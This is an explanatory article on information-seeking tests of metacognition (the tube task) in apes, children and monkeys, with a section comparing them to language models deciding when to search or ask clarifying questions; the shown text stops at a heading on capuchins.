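# Information-seeking before choice as evidence of knowing one's ignorance

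## What is the look-before-choosing test meant to show?

An information-seeking test lets a subject gather information before making a choice and measures whether it does so only when it needs to. Psychologists use such tests with animals and small children, who cannot easily say what they know and don't know. The best-known version is the tube task, which Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced in 2001 for chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. Researchers who build language models have since run into a similar problem, because a model that can search the web or question its user needs a way to decide when to do so.

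### One trial of the tube task

An ape sits behind a transparent partition, facing an experimenter. On a platform between them, two opaque tubes about 40 centimetres apart point towards the ape, which can look into either one by lowering its head to the opening. The experimenter shows the ape a piece of food and puts it into one of the tubes from the far end. On a seen trial the ape watches this happen. On an unseen trial a screen blocks its view, and the experimenter reaches into both tubes so that arm movements don't reveal where the food is. The experimenter then removes any screen and pushes the platform up to the partition, and the ape chooses a tube by touching it. It gets one choice, and receives the food only if it picks the correct tube.

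The ape may bend down and look before touching a tube, but it does not have to. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong?*, counted a look only when the ape lowered its head and body until its eyes were in line with an opening. This movement is large enough that independent observers of the same videos agreed closely on when it had happened. More generally, looking first means inspecting a hiding place before choosing, by whatever sense the task allows. For some species, smell would work as well as sight.

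### Why the measure is a difference

How often a subject looks into the tubes is not very informative alone, because it may like peering into tubes or have picked up the habit in earlier experiments. The tube task therefore compares seen trials, in which the subject watches the food go in, with unseen trials, in which it does not. The tubes, the food and the effort of bending down are the same in both. A look on a seen trial is redundant, and Marsh (2019) points out in *The Information-Seeking Paradigm* that it takes extra effort and delays the food. So a subject whose looking depends on what it knows should look on unseen trials and go straight for the right tube on seen ones. Call and Carpenter's apes and children did, on the whole, look more often when they had not seen the hiding.

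Selectivity is the percentage of trials in which a subject seeks information when it lacks the answer, minus the percentage in which it does so when it has the answer. Suppose four subjects each get 20 unseen and 20 seen trials.

| Subject | Looks on unseen trials | Looks on seen trials | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 70 points |
| B, always looks | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 points |
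| C, never looks | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 points |
| D | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 70 points |

Subject B finds the food every time, and C finds it on about 30 of the 40 trials, because it has to guess when it has not seen the food hidden. Ranking the subjects by food found would therefore put B first. But B and C each look equally often whether or not they know where the food is, so both score zero for selectivity. A and D are equally selective but make opposite errors. A looks four times when it doesn't need to, while D guesses on six trials when looking would have shown it where the food was. The two looking rates are therefore useful in addition to the difference between them.

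The comparison is imperfect because in the standard procedure the screen appears only on unseen trials, so an animal could learn during testing to bend down whenever there has been a screen. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, avoided this by hiding the food in full view of the monkeys. The experimenter passed it from hand to hand and then put her fingers into all four tubes, so the monkeys could not tell where it was.

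### What selective looking might be evidence of

Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own cognition. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* describes cooks who check the recipe at every step the first time they make a dish, then less and less as it becomes familiar. An ape that looks only when it has not seen the hiding resembles these cooks, and it may seem natural to say that both know that they do not know.

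Researchers dispute how far the description holds for the ape, partly because they distinguish first-order mental states, which are about the world, from higher-order ones, which are about other mental states. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, give the example of a subject comparing two lines. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, and the thought "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is higher-order. In the tube task, "where is the food?" is first-order, even though only an animal ignorant of the answer has any use for the question, while "I do not know where the food is" is higher-order. Researchers disagree about whether metacognition must involve higher-order thoughts. Following the psychologist Josef Perner, a review by Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describes the difficulty as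 telling *being* in a state from *knowing* that one is in it. An ape that did not see the food being hidden is certainly ignorant of its location, and its bending down to look is the evidence researchers have for anything more, such as knowledge of that ignorance.

Older experiments on the same question let an animal decline a hard trial. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes a dolphin named Natua, whom the psychologist David Smith trained to swim to one lever for a high sound and another for a low one, with a fish for each correct answer. Some sounds were hard to classify as high or low, and for those Smith added a third lever that started an easier trial. Call describes a memory version in which a monkey sees a picture, waits, and can then either take a test on the picture for a good reward or skip the test for a poor one.

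An animal can respond to uncertainty by declining or by looking, but only looking gives it the missing information. The practical differences matter more. An animal has to learn what a third lever does, often over a long course of training, and it may also learn during that training which stimuli tend to end badly and press the lever for those. Apes and monkeys already peer into places where food might be. Marsh counts this as the main advantage of the information-seeking test, since an animal that needs little training has little chance to pick up cues from it. However, experiments with levers and screens give tighter control over difficulty and can cover many kinds of material, and the tube task needs extra conditions to exclude simpler explanations of the looking.

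### When a look is worth its cost

"Look if you did not see the hiding, otherwise don't" is a rule of thumb. It follows from a more general rule:

**look when (accuracy after looking − accuracy now) × value of the reward > cost of looking**

Accuracy here is the chance of choosing the right tube. Value and cost can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. The left-hand side is what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much getting the information first improves the outcome of the choice on average.

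Suppose a reward worth 10 units is in one of two tubes, and looking into a tube takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. On an unseen trial, the subject chooses correctly half the time without looking. After one look it is right every time, because an empty tube leaves only the other. Looking therefore gains (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5 units, which is more than the effort, so the subject should look. On a seen trial, it remembers the place with an accuracy of, say, 0.98. Looking then gains only (1 − 0.98) × 10 = 0.2 units, which is less than the effort, so it should not look. But if the reward on the seen trial is worth 100 units, the gain is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, and the subject should look even though it is no less sure of the place.

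Call gives a human example. The night before a flight, he puts his passport in the front pocket of his bag. In the morning he checks that it is there, even though he clearly remembers where he put it. He does not check again thirty seconds later, and he is less likely to check at all when he goes by train, because a train ticket is easier to replace.

A subject that follows this rule can still score zero on selectivity, depending on how much the reward is worth. With the numbers above, it will look on unseen trials once the reward is worth more than 2, since 0.5 × 2 = 1, and on seen trials once the reward is worth more than 50, since 0.02 × 50 = 1. Between 2 and 50, its selectivity is a full 100 points. Below 2 it never looks, like subject C in the table, and above 50 it always looks, like subject B, so its selectivity is zero in both ranges. A zero may therefore mean that a subject's looking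 has nothing to do with what it knows, or only that the food was worth too little or too much to the subject. The study of wild macaques allowed for this by adjusting the height of the apparatus before each session, raising it to make looking easier for a monkey that never looked and lowering it to make looking harder for one that looked every time.

A subject that saw the reward being hidden may no longer know where it is when it chooses. If two minutes pass between the hiding and the choice, and accuracy from memory drops from 0.98 to 0.85, the gain from looking rises to 1.5 for a reward worth 10, and looking is worthwhile. The screen controls what the subject had a chance to learn, but the rule depends on what the subject still knows when it chooses.

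"Accuracy now" may be a self-assessment in a person weighing up a bet, but it doesn't have to be one. A robot could have one memory slot for the location of the food and two instructions: if the slot holds a location, reach there; if the slot is empty, bend down and look. This robot would have a selectivity of 100 points in the tube task without any description of its own memory, because an empty slot has different effects from a full one. Its builder could also make it sensitive to stakes, without giving it any thoughts about itself, by letting the memory trace fade with time and having the robot look whenever the trace is too weak for the size of the reward.

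Carruthers and Williams think that animal search works in a broadly similar way, in that failing to find the location in memory prompts a question about the environment. On their view, the search is sensitive to ignorance without representing it. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, likewise argues that associative learning or other non-introspective mechanisms could explain many of the behaviours that researchers have called metacognitive. High selectivity is therefore good evidence that a subject's looking depends on whether it has the answer, but the basic tube task cannot show whether the subject also has a thought about lacking the answer.

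### The same choice for a language model

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that responds to text with text. Its stored knowledge is what it can answer without tools or supplied documents, using only its weights (the numbers set by training). A tool call is a model's request to an outside program, such as a web search, and the result becomes part of the model's input. Developers usually use the word "agent" for a model that works through a task with tools.

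In the model's version of the tube task, a fact takes the place of the hidden food, and searching for the fact or asking someone who knows it takes the place of looking. A question the model can answer from stored knowledge corresponds to a seen trial, and one it can't answer corresponds to an unseen trial. As with subjects A and D, there are two possible errors. The model can make a needless search when it could already answer, or it can miss a search by answering without one it needed.

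*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives a model a task that closely resembles the ape's. In its simplest version, one of several boxes holds a prize, and the model is told the probability for each box. It can commit to a box or check one first, but each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount γ. The best policy is to commit once some box has a probability above γ and otherwise to check the likeliest box. If γ is 0.9, the model should check when two boxes are equally likely but commit when one has a probability of 0.95. The paper treats factual questions the same way. The model should retrieve a document if its chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by γ, is at least its chance of being right now. If retrieval would raise that chance to 0.9, the product is 0.81, so the model should answer without retrieving if its current chance is already higher than 0.81.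 The discount reduces the prize proportionally rather than by a fixed amount, but the model faces the same comparison as the ape.

An experimenter can control what an ape knows about the food by putting up a screen, but can't control what a model has already learned in training, and so has to measure what the model can answer. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) run each question once without a tool and once with a compulsory tool call. A poor score without the tool marks a question on which the model needs help, and the difference between the scores measures the benefit of the call. A third run, in which the model is free to choose, shows whether it calls the tool on the questions where it needs help.

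The other difficulty is that a search can mislead the searcher. A web page or an image-recognition tool can be wrong, and a model that believes it may give up a correct answer, whereas an ape that looks down a tube does not end up worse informed. Accuracy can then be lower after looking than before, in which case the best decision is not to look, even if looking takes no time or effort.

A model's tool calls can also match its needs because of something outside the model. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats each tool call as a value-of-information problem, following Howard (1966), and uses a small separate classifier to allow or block the call. The classifier reads the text of the exchange so far and a few simple features, such as whether the model has already used the same tool, but has no access to the model's internal states. If calls became more selective with this classifier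 in place, that would not be evidence that the model had registered a gap in its own knowledge.

Some facts can't be found with a search engine because only the user knows them, such as which of two files to delete or how much a trip may cost. The equivalent of looking is then to ask a clarifying question, in which the model asks the user, before acting, about something the request left open. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same rule to these questions, weighing the expected gain from an answer against the mental effort the question demands of the user. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent must submit a plan while another party knows some of the relevant facts. As controls, it includes facts that don't change the best plan. The agent doesn't know these facts either, but it would gain nothing from learning them, so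 a good agent does not ask about them.

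## Do apes and young children look only when they have not seen the hiding?

Apes and two-year-olds look more often when they have not watched the hiding, but they sometimes look when they have, and some never look at all. The evidence starts with three experiments in *Do apes and children know what they have seen?* (Call and Carpenter, 2001), in which individuals varied a good deal around the averages.

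### Six apes and two tubes

Three chimpanzees and three orangutans took part in the first experiment, at the Yerkes primate centre in the United States. Before testing, each ape had a few minutes to handle, peer through and poke at the tubes. Some of the tubes had cardboard inside that blocked the view, so looking did not always help. Each ape then had 128 trials, and on 96 of them it did not see the hiding. On half the trials the experimenter pushed the platform within reach straight away. On the other half he waited five seconds first, watching the ape with a neutral face.

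Call and Carpenter expected the apes to look less on seen trials and more when they had to wait before choosing, and both predictions held. On seen trials the apes chose the right tube every time. On unseen trials they were right 66.7% of the time when they could choose at once and 80.6% of the time after the wait, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better than chance on these trials because they looked. They were right 82.9% of the time when they had looked and 45.1% when they had not.

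The 82.9% success rate is close to the roughly 83% that a perfect searcher would average. In a third of the unseen trials, both tubes contained cardboard, so an ape could only guess, however carefully it looked. A perfect searcher would average 50% on those trials and 100% on the rest.

The effect of the wait is harder to interpret. Call and Carpenter think that an ape has to resist touching the tube in front of it in order to look, and that the wait removed this difficulty because there was nothing to touch yet. If so, an ape that fails to look may be just as aware of its ignorance as one that looks, but more impatient. Failing to look is therefore weak evidence that the ape doesn't know it is guessing.

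### Chimpanzees and children with three tubes

Checking both of two tubes takes an ape almost no effort, so Call and Carpenter used three open tubes in the second experiment. They tested eleven chimpanzees, including the three from the first experiment, and made them all wait five seconds before choosing. The chimpanzees were right on 97.2% of seen trials and 56.0% of unseen ones (chance was 33.3%), and they again looked more often on unseen trials. But three of them never looked, and only five individually did better than chance on unseen trials. Cissie, one of the three that never looked, had looked at least occasionally in the first experiment, so she must have had some idea of looking.

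The third experiment used the same three tubes with twelve children aged 27 to 32 months, who were looking for stickers or small toys. The children first practised touching the container they wanted, with upturned bowls they could not look into. Ten of the twelve then looked into the tubes on trials where they had not seen the hiding, seven of them on the first such trial. Unlike the apes, the children looked only slightly more after a wait, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

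| | Six apes, two tubes | Eleven chimpanzees, three tubes | Twelve children, three tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per subject | 128 | 48 | 18 |
| Correct by guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Correct, seen trials | 100% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Correct, unseen trials, no wait | 66.7% | (always a wait) | 68.3% |
| Correct, unseen trials, five-second wait | 80.6% | 56.0% | 76.4% |
| Correct, unseen trials, after looking | 82.9% | 81.6% | 97.3% |
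| Correct, unseen trials, without looking | 45.1% | 45.8% | 30.2% |
| Subjects that never looked | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Children almost always found the sticker when they looked, but did no better than chance when they didn't. The chimpanzees' 81.6% is less impressive than the nearly identical figure from the first experiment, because looking into all three open tubes always reveals the food. After a single look into an empty tube, most of the chimpanzees chose one of the other tubes, but one, Rita, usually chose the empty one.

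### Does the search stop once the subject has the answer?

If an ape looks because it doesn't know where the food is, it should stop once it knows. For trials where the subject had not seen the food being hidden, Call and Carpenter therefore classified each search by when it ended. In an efficient search, the subject looks into one tube after another until it has seen the food or has nothing more to learn, and then chooses. An excessive search continues past that point, and an insufficient search ends before it.

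In the first experiment, every ape searched efficiently in about half of the trials in which it looked. In the other half, the group searched too much about as often as too little. Three apes did both equally often, and the remaining three did one more often. Chantek, an orangutan who had spent part of his upbringing in a human home, mostly searched too little because he stopped after his first look whatever he found, as one would expect from a fixed routine. The chimpanzee Travis and the orangutan Solok more often searched too much. They usually stopped once they had found the food, but kept looking after both empty and blocked tubes. Cissie and the chimpanzee Jesse kept looking after an empty tube but stopped about half the time after a blocked one.

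With three tubes, the chimpanzees' excessive searches were about as common as their efficient ones, and insufficient searches were rarer. When a chimpanzee found the food on its first look, it kept looking in half of the trials. In nearly half of the excessive searches, it went back to a tube it had already inspected. It is hard to see what the animal could have learned from these looks, and Call and Carpenter suggest that chimpanzees may simply like looking through open tubes. If so, the liking was limited, since a chimpanzee that found the food on its second look kept looking in fewer than a quarter of cases.

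The children made better searches than the apes. Most were efficient, and the children almost always stopped once they had seen the sticker. Most of their excessive searches involved checking the third tube after finding the other two empty, which counts as excessive because the sticker can't be anywhere else. A few apes and children occasionally chose the third tube by exclusion, without looking inside. Checking the last tube is logically unnecessary, but it takes little effort and seems a much milder failing than looking around after finding the sticker.

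### How solid is the original result?

Three animals per species is very few, and small groups have remained common. The database page *Experiments on metacognition in orangutan* lists three orangutans each for Call and Carpenter's experiments, a 2012 study by Marsh and MacDonald, and a 2016 study by Mulcahy. It lists seven each for two larger studies, one of them by Call, who later gave a version of the tube task to 26 apes of four species. The three experiments of 2001 were also not fully independent, since three chimpanzees took part in two of them.

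Call and Carpenter used one-tailed tests because they had predicted the direction of each difference. Such tests ignore the possibility of a difference in the opposite direction and so reach significance more easily. For the main result of the first experiment, which compared looking on seen and unseen trials, the published test statistic gives a p value of about 0.04 on a one-tailed test but about 0.08 on a two-tailed one, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. In the second and third experiments, the same comparison is significant on either test. The six apes alone would therefore be weak evidence that apes look selectively, and the result depends a good deal on the eleven chimpanzees tested later.

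The average over eleven chimpanzees also describes the group poorly, because some looked regularly, some looked for a while and then stopped, and three never looked. Animals that looked more often on unseen trials found more food on those trials (correlation 0.96). The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that *some* chimpanzees look when they need to than it is for any claim about chimpanzees in general. A subject that never looks may also have a reason not to. Call and Carpenter expected that children somewhat older than those they tested would stop looking into the tubes because they would consider peeking to be cheating.

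Of the eight chimpanzees that ever looked in the second experiment, four did so on their first unseen trial. The others started on their 2nd, 6th, 17th and 25th. Call and Carpenter point out that looking appeared suddenly in these animals, without the gradual rise typical of trial-and-error learning. They consider sudden insight and very fast associative learning as explanations, but say they cannot decide between them.

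This matters more for the late starters. A chimpanzee that guesses for 16 trials, then happens to peer into a tube and gets a piece of banana, may have learned from that one success that peering leads to food. Its later looks would then be poor evidence about what it knew beforehand. The four that looked on their first unseen trial can't have learned this during the test, although they may well have learned something similar before it. In the first experiment, five of the six apes looked on their first unseen trial.

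Call and Carpenter themselves raise another possibility, that the apes tracked what they had *seen* rather than what they *knew*. A larger sample in the ordinary tube task would not separate the two, because an ape that saw the food go in also knows where it is.

### When the missing fact is not where the food is

Foraging animals look for food they can't see, and they don't obviously need metacognition to do it. An ape in the tube task might just be searching until it sees food. Several researchers have therefore changed what the ape has to find out.

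Beran, Smith and Perdue (2013), in *Language-Trained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Name What They Have Seen but Look First*, tested three chimpanzees that had learned from an early age to label objects with symbols on a keyboard. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Like Humans, Chimpanzees Know What They Know*, an experimenter put a treat such as a raisin or a peanut into a container, then tilted the container towards the chimpanzee or away from it. To get the treat, the chimpanzee had to press the symbol for it. If it had not seen the treat, it could guess, or it could walk over and look inside the container first. In two experiments, the chimpanzees were significantly more likely to look before naming the treat when they could not know what was in the container than when they had seen it.

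In the naming task, the chimpanzee always knows where the food is but may not know what it is. Finding the food also doesn't end the task, because the chimpanzee then has to turn away from it and go to press a key. Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018), in *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, argue that criticisms based on beliefs about the food's location, or on a routine of searching for food, therefore don't apply to this task. That seems right, but a simpler explanation is still possible, in which seeing a raisin prompts the chimpanzee to press "raisin", and a chimpanzee that has seen nothing has no particular key to press and so is free to wander over to the container.

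Perdue and colleagues then tested three chimpanzees, Lana, Sherman and Mercury. All three had already taken part in the naming study, so the later results do not come from a fresh sample. Five lidded containers stood out of reach, one of them with a marshmallow inside. The experimenter lifted one lid to show the chimpanzee either the marshmallow or an empty container. The chimpanzee could then use a piece of plastic pipe to lift lids itself, but it had to hand the pipe back before it could point to a container.

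At first the experimenters handed over the pipe on every trial, and the chimpanzees searched whether they needed to or not. When Sherman had just seen the marshmallow, 22 of his 24 searches were of the container he had seen it in. The experimenters then made the pipe optional. A chimpanzee could point to a container immediately, or it could reach about a metre to the side for the pipe, in which case the tray moved out of pointing range until the chimpanzee returned the pipe. Over 72 trials, none of the three was reliably selective in the first half, but in the second half all three took the pipe more often after seeing an empty container than after seeing the marshmallow. So they had searched too much at first partly because searching took so little effort. But they also needed practice with the optional pipe before they used it selectively, which makes the result less spontaneous than if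 they had looked selectively from the first trial on which they hadn't seen the hiding.

In their last experiment, Perdue and colleagues hid foods that the chimpanzees liked to different degrees. A chimpanzee that had seen only the less-preferred food had reason to keep searching, even though it knew where to find something to eat. All three chimpanzees used the tool when they needed it to find the best item and chose at once when they didn't. An animal that points to wherever it has seen food would have chosen the less-preferred food.

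Other researchers had apes look for a property of a tool. *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* (Bohn, Allritz and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study by Mulcahy (2016) in which three orangutans had to choose between two skewers with food visibly attached. One skewer was broken, and opaque tubes covered both. The orangutans sometimes looked into the tubes, but at first they did not look significantly more often when they needed to. Two of the three became selective only when Mulcahy mixed these trials with ordinary food trials in a follow-up. Marsh counts the study as showing that apes gather information about tools more often when they need it, but only the follow-up showed this, and the orangutans may have carried over a habit from the food trials.

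Bohn and colleagues first gave seven chimpanzees and seven orangutans a tool task. An ape had to pick one of three sticks, two 10 centimetres long and one 20 centimetres long. Only the long one would reach a banana pellet on another table. On seen trials, the ape had five seconds to view the sticks before the experimenter put a low barrier in front of them. On unseen trials, the barrier was there from the start. On both kinds of trial, the ape then had five seconds to move forward and rise up to look over the barrier. Because the barrier was in place at the moment of choice on every trial, an ape that looked whenever it saw a barrier would have looked equally often on seen and unseen trials.

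The apes looked more often on unseen trials than on seen ones from the first block of tool trials, before they had searched for any food in this set-up. On unseen trials, they picked the long stick more often than chance only if they had looked. They looked more once the researchers hid food instead of tools, and kept looking about as often when the tools returned. Bohn and colleagues suggest that food is a stronger incentive, but acknowledge that more practice might have had the same effect, since there was no comparison group without food trials.

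The apes also looked less when the ends of the sticks stuck out from under the barrier, although they still couldn't tell which stick was the long one. Bohn and colleagues offer two explanations. The visible ends may have tempted the apes to point before looking, much as the tubes may have done for the apes that didn't have to wait. Or seeing that there were sticks may have made the apes feel more certain. If the first explanation is right, a good part of the variation in looking reflects self-control rather than knowledge.

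A stick that fetches a banana pellet still helps an ape get food, and Bohn and colleagues concede that a broader foraging strategy could also cover tools. Matthias Allritz, one of the researchers, said in a statement published by the Max Planck Society that apes could have a number of reasons for searching for missing information. He said the study "rules out at least one killjoy explanation", namely that apes search aimlessly in the hope of finding food.

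### Infants who turn to a parent

Unlike the apes in these experiments, small children can also turn to a parent who knows the answer. *How toddlers make decisions under uncertainty*, a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, gives the example of a two-year-old who looks puzzled at a complicated new toy and turns to a caregiver for help. *Growing Communicators*, a 2026 study of toddlers' communication outside the laboratory, found that just over 8% of the interactions observed, or about five an hour, were attempts to get information or help. These counts don't show whether the toddlers asked only when they needed to. To test that, an experimenter has to control what the child knows.

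Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and the infant pointed to the box it wanted. On some trials a curtain blocked the infant's view of the hiding. On the others the infant saw where the toy went, but then had to remember the place for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds while the curtain hid both boxes. Half of the infants had learned in two practice trials that if they looked their parent in the eye, the parent would push the correct box forward. The other half had no such help. Each infant had at most ten test trials.

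When they pointed, the infants who could ask for help were right 66% of the time, against 56% for the others. Both groups pointed correctly on the same share of all trials, but the infants who could ask pointed wrongly on a smaller share, so on the whole their requests replaced wrong answers. If they had asked at random, they would have given up some right answers too. If they had only been more motivated, because involving a parent made the game more fun, they should have pointed correctly on a larger share of all trials than the other group.

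The infants asked for help more often on unseen trials than on seen ones. They may have learned this in practice, since both practice trials with the parent were unseen. The seen trials are therefore more informative. On these, infants who could ask for help were more accurate than those who could not (69% against 57%), and they asked more often after longer delays. Every infant had watched the hiding on these trials, so the increase in asking must have come from what they still remembered or from the length of the wait itself.

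Goupil and colleagues also considered whether infants turn to a parent by default when no answer comes to mind, perhaps for comfort. Fifteen infants in the group without help sometimes turned to their parents, but no more often after long delays or on unseen trials. This is evidence against the idea but doesn't fully rule it out, because these parents never responded, and infants who have learned that a parent will help may be more likely to turn to one for any reason.

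Like the chimpanzees, the infants varied widely around the average. Fourteen of the 40 who could ask for help never did, and they were right only 56% of the time, like the group without help. Two asked on every trial, which was the best way to get toys because the parent always knew the right box. Another 51 infants were left out of the results, 21 because they had not pointed to a box in the practice trials and others because they were too fussy or refused to take part. The findings therefore describe the infants who could manage the game, and the analysis of when infants asked includes only 21 of those infants.

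The infants shared their uncertainty with a parent, and Goupil and colleagues infer from this that the infants consciously experienced it. They assume that one has to be conscious of a state to communicate it. This inference goes well beyond the data. Parents can tell from a newborn's cry that it is hungry, but it would be rash to conclude that the newborn is reporting on its own hunger. The infants' eye contact may have been closer to a report, but the experiment can't show that it was.

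Some evidence comes from even younger infants. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise (2020), in *I don’t know but I know who to ask*, conclude that 12-month-olds, many of whom can neither talk nor point, actively seek information from knowledgeable adults. Kim, Sodian and Proust (2020), in *12- and 24-Month-Old Infants’ Search Behavior Under Informational Uncertainty*, varied how much the infant could know instead of only showing or concealing the hiding. The experimenter hid a toy when there were one, two or three boxes on a tray, then added boxes if necessary so that the infant always faced three. An infant who had kept track could be certain where the toy was if there had been one box at the hiding, could narrow it down to two boxes if there had been two, and could only guess if there had been three.

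The 69 infants in this experiment had no chance to look before choosing, so the researchers measured how long they took to touch a box. The delay grew with the number of possible hiding places, similarly at both ages, although only the difference between one box and three was reliable on its own. The one-box trials were meant to leave infants certain of the toy's location, but only 37 of the 69 found it at the first attempt, compared with 38 when there were two possible boxes. Many had evidently lost track of the one box, so they were uncertain on those trials too. Infants also took longer before a wrong choice than before a right one, about 3.5 seconds against 3.0. Kim and colleagues note that the extra half-second may reflect uncertainty, or just the time it takes to search memory and find nothing.

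## Do monkeys look first when they are ignorant?

Macaques generally look first when they are ignorant, but the results for capuchins are mixed. Capuchins are New World monkeys, from the Americas, and are more distantly related to apes than macaques, which are Old World monkeys, from Africa and Asia. The contrast may mean that only some primates adjust their searching to what they know, or it may come from differences in how researchers trained and tested the two kinds of monkey.

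### Rhesus macaques and four tubes

In 2004, Hampton, Zivin and Murray gave the tube task to rhesus macaques. They used four opaque tubes, so a guess would succeed only a quarter of the time, and let the monkeys see the food being hidden on half of the trials. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (Jordan, Allritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the macaques checked the tubes when they had not seen the hiding and chose at once when they had. On unseen trials they looked often but not always, and looking made them more accurate.

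Like the apes, these monkeys had many trials each, so they could have learned during the test when to look. Giving each animal a single trial is one way to rule this out.

### One trial per monkey

Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous metacognition in rhesus monkeys*, tested this with 120 free-ranging rhesus macaques that had no training on the apparatus. Two opaque tubes lay on the ground in a V that pointed towards the monkey, with a gap between the tubes at the point. The experimenter put food into the far end of one tube, either in view of the monkey or out of its sight. The monkey could run straight to one of the far ends, or it could go first to the gap, where it could see into both tubes. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to run to the correct end, while the others tended to go to the gap first.

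However, a monkey that doesn't know which end to run to might head for the middle just because it is halfway. Rosati and Santos therefore also used a single tube with no opening in the centre, so a monkey couldn't see inside from there. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don’t Know Something?*, the monkeys rarely approached the centre of this tube, even when they had not seen which end the food was in.

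This is good evidence that the monkeys were not just going to the centre as a compromise between the two options. It is weaker evidence for the press release's further conclusion that they were aware they could learn nothing there, because the centre of the single tube had neither a view nor an opening. A monkey would behave the same way if it simply peered into any gap near hidden food unless it already had somewhere to run. A better comparison would be a tube with a central opening that visibly led nowhere.

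In their review, Subias and colleagues also think that the experiment has too few controls to be strong evidence of metacognition by itself. Each monkey had only one trial, in which it either saw the hiding or didn't, so the experiment can't show how many individual monkeys are selective. But it does rule out learning during the test, which is hard to do in experiments with many trials. Rosati and Santos call it the first evidence that nonhumans seek information in situations they have no experience of. That claim is defensible because the apes tested in 2001 had handled and looked through their tubes beforehand, although free-ranging monkeys have presumably looked into many holes before.

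### Ten wild macaques over many trials

Subias and colleagues studied wild Japanese macaques, comparing each monkey with itself. About 30 monkeys started training and ten completed the experiment. During training, plugs in the four tubes stopped the monkeys from looking inside, so they had to watch the food go in and remember where it was. The researchers then removed the plugs for the test, which had equal numbers of obvious and ambiguous trials. In obvious trials, the experimenter put a finger into only one tube. In ambiguous trials, she put her fingers into all four.

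The monkeys looked on 82% of the ambiguous trials and 44% of the obvious ones. Eight of the ten looked significantly more often when the location was ambiguous. Of the other two, Gattsu did so only when looking was easy and the food was a peanut, and Yubisashi looked on almost every trial of either kind. The monkeys needed to look on the ambiguous trials, where they chose correctly 82% of the time after looking and about 25% of the time without looking, which is no better than guessing. On obvious trials they chose correctly 99% of the time without looking.

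When the monkeys did look on obvious trials, their first look was into the correct tube 95% of the time, so they remembered where the food was and looked anyway. They may have been double-checking, like Call with his passport, or they may just have liked seeing food. On ambiguous trials, they hardly ever kept looking after finding the food, unlike Call and Carpenter's chimpanzees.

One monkey, Paku, didn't look once in more than five sessions while the researchers were trying to find a suitable height for the apparatus. They then gave him two sessions of ambiguous trials in which they made looking as easy as possible, and he started to look. In the test proper he looked on 93% of the ambiguous trials and 19% of the obvious ones, which made him the most selective of the ten monkeys. The extra sessions may have taught him to look, but they contained no obvious trials and so can't have taught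 him when not to. He could have learned that earlier, though, because all ten monkeys had practised choosing from memory. Paku's case is a good reason not to conclude too much when an animal never looks.

### Uncovering a picture bit by bit

In the tube task, an animal that sees the food learns everything it needs at once. Tu, Pani and Hampton (2015) gave rhesus macaques information in smaller amounts. According to *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) monitor evolving decisions to control adaptive information seeking* (Brady and Hampton, 2021), the monkeys classified pictures on a screen as birds, fish, flowers or people. A grey cover hid the picture at first, and each touch of a button removed part of the cover. The monkey could classify the picture at any time, so after every touch it chose between answering and uncovering more.

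The monkeys touched the cover more times when each touch removed a smaller piece of it. When the researchers shrank the picture to fit under a single piece, the monkeys generally kept touching until they removed that piece. In a third experiment, they touched more when the information revealed was insufficient than when it was more than enough.

Brady and Hampton point out weaknesses in all three results. The monkeys saw the different piece sizes one after another, so they could have learned a fixed number of touches for each. With the shrunken picture, they could have kept touching until something other than blank screen appeared. In the third experiment, they often uncovered more than they needed.

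Brady and Hampton therefore made the amount of information unpredictable. They showed five rhesus macaques pictures that started completely dark and became brighter by a random amount each time the monkey chose to brighten them. The monkeys brightened a picture more times if the first attempt had made little difference, so they were not just brightening each picture a fixed number of times. But they might have been waiting for a certain brightness.

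To test this, the researchers added a few pictures that belonged to none of the four categories and became no easier to classify as they brightened. On average, the monkeys brightened these about three more times than ordinary dark pictures before answering. With five animals, the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.024, against a corrected threshold of 0.025). The odd pictures also turned into ordinary ones after enough attempts, so that the monkeys could still earn a reward, and the monkeys may have learned to wait for the change. Brady and Hampton reply that a monkey would still have to recognise the picture as unclassifiable to do this. That is true, but the monkey might only need to notice that the picture was of an unfamiliar kind.

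The last experiment is more convincing. On some trials the picture stayed at one of four brightness levels after the first attempt, which let the researchers measure how well the monkeys could classify it at each level. The brighter the picture, the more accurate the monkeys were and the less often they tried to brighten it again.

This adds to the evidence from the tube task because no single event, like seeing the food, marks when the monkey has its answer. The monkey has to stop brightening the picture at some point, and on the whole these monkeys stopped sooner when they were more likely to be right. A monkey could do this without any thought about its own uncertainty, if it brightened the picture until one of the four answers attracted it strongly enough.

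The monkeys also tended to brighten pictures more than they needed to. At the same brightness, they were more likely to brighten a picture again if it had taken them several attempts to reach that level than if it had taken one. The picture looked the same in both cases, so they must sometimes have kept searching just because they had already been doing it.

### Capuchins that search regardless

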